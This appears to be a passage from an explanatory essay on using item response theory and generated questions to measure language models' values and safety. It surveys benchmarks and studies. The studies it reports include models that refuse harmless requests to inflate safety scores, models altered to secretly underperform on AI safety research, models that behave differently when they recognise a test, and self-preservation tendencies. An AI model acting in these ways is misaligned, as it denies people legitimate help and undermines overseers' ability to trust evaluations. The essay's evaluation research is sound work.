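In a test with four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, scores were nearly identical on an existing benchmark but varied more on the generated questions. Yao and colleagues treat the near-identical scores as a sign of a poor benchmark, partly because DeepSeek-R1 comes from China and Gemini from the United States. This reasoning assumes that the models' values differ, which the test is meant to detect. In their user study, 15 people gave the site a high usability score, which is evidence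 of popularity but does not settle whether the models' scores are valid.

The site's default ranking also averages each model's scores across all the dimensions. This makes sense for safety risks, where one end of the scale is clearly better, but less so for the ten human values in Schwartz's theory, which include both tradition and stimulation. A model that scores high on both is not clearly better than one that favours either. Users can compare models on such values more sensibly by setting their own weights.

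### AdAEM

*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built solely to find differences in values. One of its questions is whether progressive teaching methods in primary schools could undermine traditional ones that have kept education stable. A model can emphasise tradition or independent thinking without being wrong. In GETA's question about the nurse and the surgeon, by contrast, one kind of answer passes and the other fails.

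AdAEM scores a question with

score = Σᵢ αᵢ KL[pᵢ ‖ p_M] + (β/2) Σᵢ Σᵥ |p̂(v) − pᵢ(v)|

Here pᵢ is the distribution of values in model i's answers, and p_M is the average of these distributions over all models, weighted by αᵢ. The first part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all models express the same values. In the second part, p̂ describes the values expressed in the question. This part rewards answers that differ from the question's slant, so that the models don't simply echo it. As a side effect, it also rewards a slanted question that every model rejects in the same way.

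Suppose two models, weighted equally, each answer a question and may or may not appeal to tradition. The divergence, in bits, is as follows.

| Chance that model 1 appeals to tradition | Chance that model 2 does | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

The last two rows get the same score, which is appropriate when neither side is better. The second row shows an advantage over Ask-E's reward, which gives credit for splits between two identical but erratic models. AdAEM loses some of this advantage in practice because it samples one opinion per model at each refinement step, so two identical models can look different by chance.

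The search starts with 1,535 general questions. At each of 1,500 steps, AdAEM chooses a topic that has scored well or that it has rarely tried, and has models write new questions about it. It then alternates between finding opinions that express each model's values and differ from the other models' opinions, and rewriting the question to draw out those differences more strongly. Four cheaper models guide the rewriting, and a panel of nine models scores the result. The search produced 12,310 questions. Different models contributed different material, and newer versions of GPT brought in more recent events.

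To compare 16 models, Duan and colleagues extracted the reasons in each answer and recorded which of Schwartz's ten values those reasons expressed. An answer counts as expressing a value if any of its reasons does, so a longer answer with more reasons may seem to express more values. A rating system then turned the comparisons between models into a win rate for each model and value.

To check the test's validity, the researchers instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to favour a particular value. Its scores rose by 31% on that value and 17% on related values, and fell by 58% on opposing values. The test clearly detects a strong, deliberate change. Small differences between models without such instructions are harder to interpret, particularly because the same model's values shifted with the topic. GLM-4, for instance, put more weight on security in questions about beliefs than about technology.

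Duan and colleagues also found that AdAEM separated four models better than three older tests did. At least three of the four were on the panel used to select the questions, so the selection process produced some of this separation.

### Measuring a difference in values

Even if neither side of a values question is better, a useful test needs questions that rank models consistently on each value. Suppose model 1 appeals to tradition more than model 2 on half of the questions and less on the other half. Every question could have a high divergence, yet the total would show no difference in how much they value tradition. AdAEM's score cannot distinguish this case from one in which model 1 appeals to tradition more on every question.

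A developer can check a question by correlating how strongly each model expresses tradition on it with how strongly the model does so on the other questions. This is the same calculation as the point-biserial correlation, except that a high score means "more traditional" instead of "more capable". Duan and colleagues did a similar check on the whole test by dividing the questions into five random parts. The results agreed well, with a reliability of 0.90. A test with good overall agreement can still contain questions that score in the wrong direction or measure nothing, so rewarding a question writer would require checking each question.

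## Safety tests: separating models by how well they are aligned

A developer can check whether stronger models do better on a mathematics item because the item has a correct answer and people broadly agree on which models are stronger. Safety tests usually rely on a judge model instead of an answer key, as GETA does, and there is no agreed ranking of models by alignment. Discrimination within a test measures only how well an item agrees with the other items, so if most of those items call for a refusal, the most cautious model will look like the best aligned one.

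### Eight benchmarks and three dimensions

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. They removed items that were unanswered or gave every model the same result, which left 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many measurements. For the 134 models with complete scores, one trait explained 47% of the variation in the estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

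| Benchmark | Content | Items | Scoring method | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 296 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | 438 | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harmful requests | 676 | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
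| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 817 | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harmful requests | 802 | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Health requests | 200 | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.89), so an average that includes both counts one behaviour twice.

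It is fairly certain that these benchmarks measure more than one trait, because a separate analysis of the individual items also ruled out a single dimension. Some statistical criteria favoured two traits, but Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly choose between two and three.

The names only describe which benchmarks go together, and some fit poorly. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching set phrases, so they may go together partly because both depend on whether a model refuses in the expected words.

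### A model that refuses everything

Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model could in principle do well on both kinds of test, but a single safety score can hide whether it does.

Suppose a test contains 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model gets a point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one.

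| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Overcautious | 85 | 2 | 87 |
| Sensible | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Permissive | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The model that refuses everything has the highest safety score, although it is useless. Suppose a question writer submits three new items. The table shows the point-biserial correlation of each item with the safety score, and with the score on only the requests that share the item's label.

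| New item | Models that pass | Correlation with safety score | Correlation within its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, labelled harmful | All except the permissive one | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Harmless request, labelled harmless | Sensible and permissive | −0.63 | 0.99 |
| Harmless request, labelled harmful | Overcautious and the one that refuses everything | 0.63 | 0.74 |

If the reward depends on the single safety score, the writer gets too little for a good test of overcaution and is rewarded for labeling a harmless request as harmful. Scoring models separately on harmful and harmless requests fixes the first problem. It doesn't reveal the wrong label, because the models that refuse the mislabeled request also refuse the largest number of harmful ones, so someone has to check the label itself.

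This weakness also exists in a published benchmark. R-Judge asks a model whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, which gives

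F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

When 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones avoids the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

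A reward for precise measurement can also favour caution. Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items. The rank correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing harmless requests raised the average. The reversed version is easier to measure because all three benchmarks reward refusal, but it measures strictness. A developer who wants safe and useful models should score refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

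### Short safety tests

Rivera and colleagues also built a 25-item test for each of the three dimensions, 75 items in total. They repeatedly chose items using three quarters of the models and tested those items on the remaining models.

| Dimension | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
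| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The chosen items clearly helped with truthfulness but hardly at all with contextual harm. An online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. That seems too small, because such errors would leave the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations close to 1. The errors are more likely to be measured on the benchmarks' own scale, from 0 to 1.

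Estimation error also affected safety items. When Rivera and colleagues refitted the 25 steepest AdvBench items on different models, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without a statistical correction and 68% with it.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues studied six safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 ranked the models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full benchmark's ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random items did better in large samples, reaching 0.97 with about 3,000 items while the adaptive method reached 0.82.

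Ability estimates can also separate models that have nearly perfect scores. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The gaps near the top are imprecise, though. A model that scores 99.9% on this benchmark's 1,000 items has failed only one, so one different answer could change its estimate considerably.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one safety ability to each benchmark and did not compare the abilities across benchmarks. Their analysis therefore could not reveal a conflict like the one between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, although they acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. Both studies aimed to reproduce a longer test with a shorter one, so if the longer test measures caution, the shorter one will too.

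### A test with one main dimension

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found that models' scores on different behaviours were much more closely related. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and accepting correction. The scenarios apply pressure, for instance through conflicting instructions or a user who becomes more insistent over several messages. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. One underlying trait explained 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next explained only 7.8%.

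The scoring rule may explain part of the difference from the eight benchmarks. Top marks required an answer that was both appropriate and helpful, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. A single judge also scored every behaviour, so a bias towards a model's general style could have raised all of that model's scores. The number of dimensions therefore depends on the items and the judge as well as the models.

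Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit, with a weight of −0.11 on the common trait. Petrova and Burden suggest a tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but with 24 models, a weight this small could easily be due to chance.

Their results also suggest that a question writer could separate current models with items about protecting privacy, where average scores ranged from 1.22 to 5.00. The average score for refusing to produce harmful content was 4.65 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish the better models.

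### Known groups and Bloom

The known-groups method checks a test by giving it to groups that differ in a known way and seeing whether their scores differ as expected. With language models, a developer can create the groups by giving one copy of a model a bad tendency and leaving another copy unchanged. The developer then knows which one should do worse, without having to rank real models.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used this method to check an Anthropic tool that generates tests of a chosen behaviour. Bloom has four stages:

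1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, and any example conversations, and explains how the behaviour might appear.
2. A model writes detailed scenarios that could bring it out.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any software tools.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the results.

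The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

For the check, Gupta and colleagues chose ten unusual tendencies, such as flattery, excessive deference to users and secretly doing poor work on AI safety research. They used hidden instructions to give each tendency to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and the researchers repeated this three times. Neither the model playing the user nor the judge had access to the hidden instructions.

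Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten tendencies, with or without example conversations. The exception was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The two versions did not really differ in this tendency, so the failure to separate them does not necessarily mean the test was faulty. The scores alone could not have shown this, because a test that missed self-promotion entirely would also have scored both versions similarly.

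How well the scenarios separated altered models from ordinary ones depended heavily on which model acted them out. In tests for a tendency to become more and more cheerful during a conversation, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and by about 6 points when the other models did. The scenarios were the same, so a developer cannot judge how well a scenario separates models without considering which model acts it out.

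The results also depend on which model judges the conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, the highest of the 11 judges tested. This probably slightly overstates its accuracy, since Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying its mistakes. When they repeated Bloom's scenarios five times, scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages, so one conversation is weak evidence about a single scenario.

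A developer could reward a question writer for the rate of bad behaviour in the altered model minus the rate in the ordinary one. This is a signed reward, like the one for two solvers, except that the developer already knows which model should do better. It needs safeguards because, if hidden instructions create the tendency to behave badly, a question asking a model to reveal its instructions could separate the two versions without measuring their behaviour. The developer would make the reward harder to exploit by using several methods to create each tendency, including further training, and by holding back some altered models.

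The groups should also include a model that refuses too much. Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Applying this instruction to every item raised the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69, a large change. A writer tested only against overly permissive models would have no reason to write items that expose this kind of caution.

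### Capability as a confound

A safety item can separate models for the wrong reason if it mainly measures how capable they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture the most variation between models, and calculated that score's rank correlation with various safety and alignment tests.

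The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both of which researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. People prefer competent answers, so these two tests were likely to reflect capability.

The common trait that Petrova and Burden found had a correlation of 0.72 with a general capability index across 19 models, so capability could account for about half of the variation in that trait. Part of this correlation might exist because more capable models are in fact better aligned, since the companies that build the strongest models may also invest more in alignment training. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error rather than alignment.

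In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the relationship between models' knowledge and their behaviour can change direction. They measured knowledge with MMLU and GPQA and correlated it with three kinds of behaviour, then added newer models for two of those behaviours.

| Behaviour | Correlation, original models | Correlation, with added models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | not measured |
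| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The original panel had 20 or 21 models, and the larger one had 40 or 41. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. In an earlier result from the same project, models that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. A correction for capability based on one small panel may therefore be wrong for another panel.

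On some safety tests, a lack of capability can look like safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. WMDP, a benchmark used by Spagliardi and colleagues, asks about biology that could help someone make a weapon and counts a correct answer as unsafe. That is a sensible measure of dangerous knowledge, but a model that knows little biology will appear safe whatever its intentions or training.

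Rewarding items for being unrelated to capability would also reward random noise. Ren and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks. It is more useful to compare models of similar capability and check whether the item still agrees with other evidence about safety. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. Both concern harmful compliance, so the result supports using AgentHarm to measure that behaviour, but not safety in general.

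Known groups help here as well. If the altered and ordinary versions come from the same model, they have roughly the same knowledge, so an item that only measures capability will not separate them.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose two models both comply with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use. One of them recognises half of the test items as tests and refuses them all, so its measured compliance rate falls to 10%. The test then separates two models that are equally safe in practice. A question writer rewarded for that gap would learn to make its questions look more like a test.

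Test recognition is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Gupta and colleagues also saw repeated signs that newer Claude models and Grok 4 recognized tests.

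Removing the conversations in which a model mentions a test does not rule out that it recognized a test in the others. Heidari and colleagues studied the internal activity of six open-weight models and found a pattern in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the pattern barely predicted which answers did. For its own audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but says this cannot rule out subtler forms of awareness.

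It is less clear how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models harmful requests from HarmBench, both in their original form and with different wording added. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

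Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in ordinary use, but their figures only partly support this. If models behaved well mainly to impress a grader, they should have been less careful when told the situation was real. Both phrases may simply have made the request seem more serious.

Other evidence on whether models behave better when they recognise a test is also mixed. An Alignment Forum post, *models may behave worse when eval aware*, challenges the assumption that they always do, but it also cites Anthropic results in which a Claude Opus model misbehaved less when it mentioned a test and more when researchers suppressed its awareness. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, suppressing awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tested. A developer therefore cannot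 correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

More natural wording may help somewhat. Nayan and colleagues asked models to tell tests from ordinary use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.71 on ordinary transcripts. On prompts that varied the format separately from the purpose, the best score was 0.62, and some models that had done well fell to about chance, apparently because they had been relying on the format of benchmarks. But the models' internal activity still differed between tests and ordinary use after the researchers reworded the prompts, so rewording alone does not guarantee that a model will treat a test as ordinary use.

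Before rewarding an item, a developer can present it with and without signs that it is a test, and check that it separates the altered model from the ordinary one in both cases. Irregular answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, are also a warning that a model's score may not reflect its usual behaviour.
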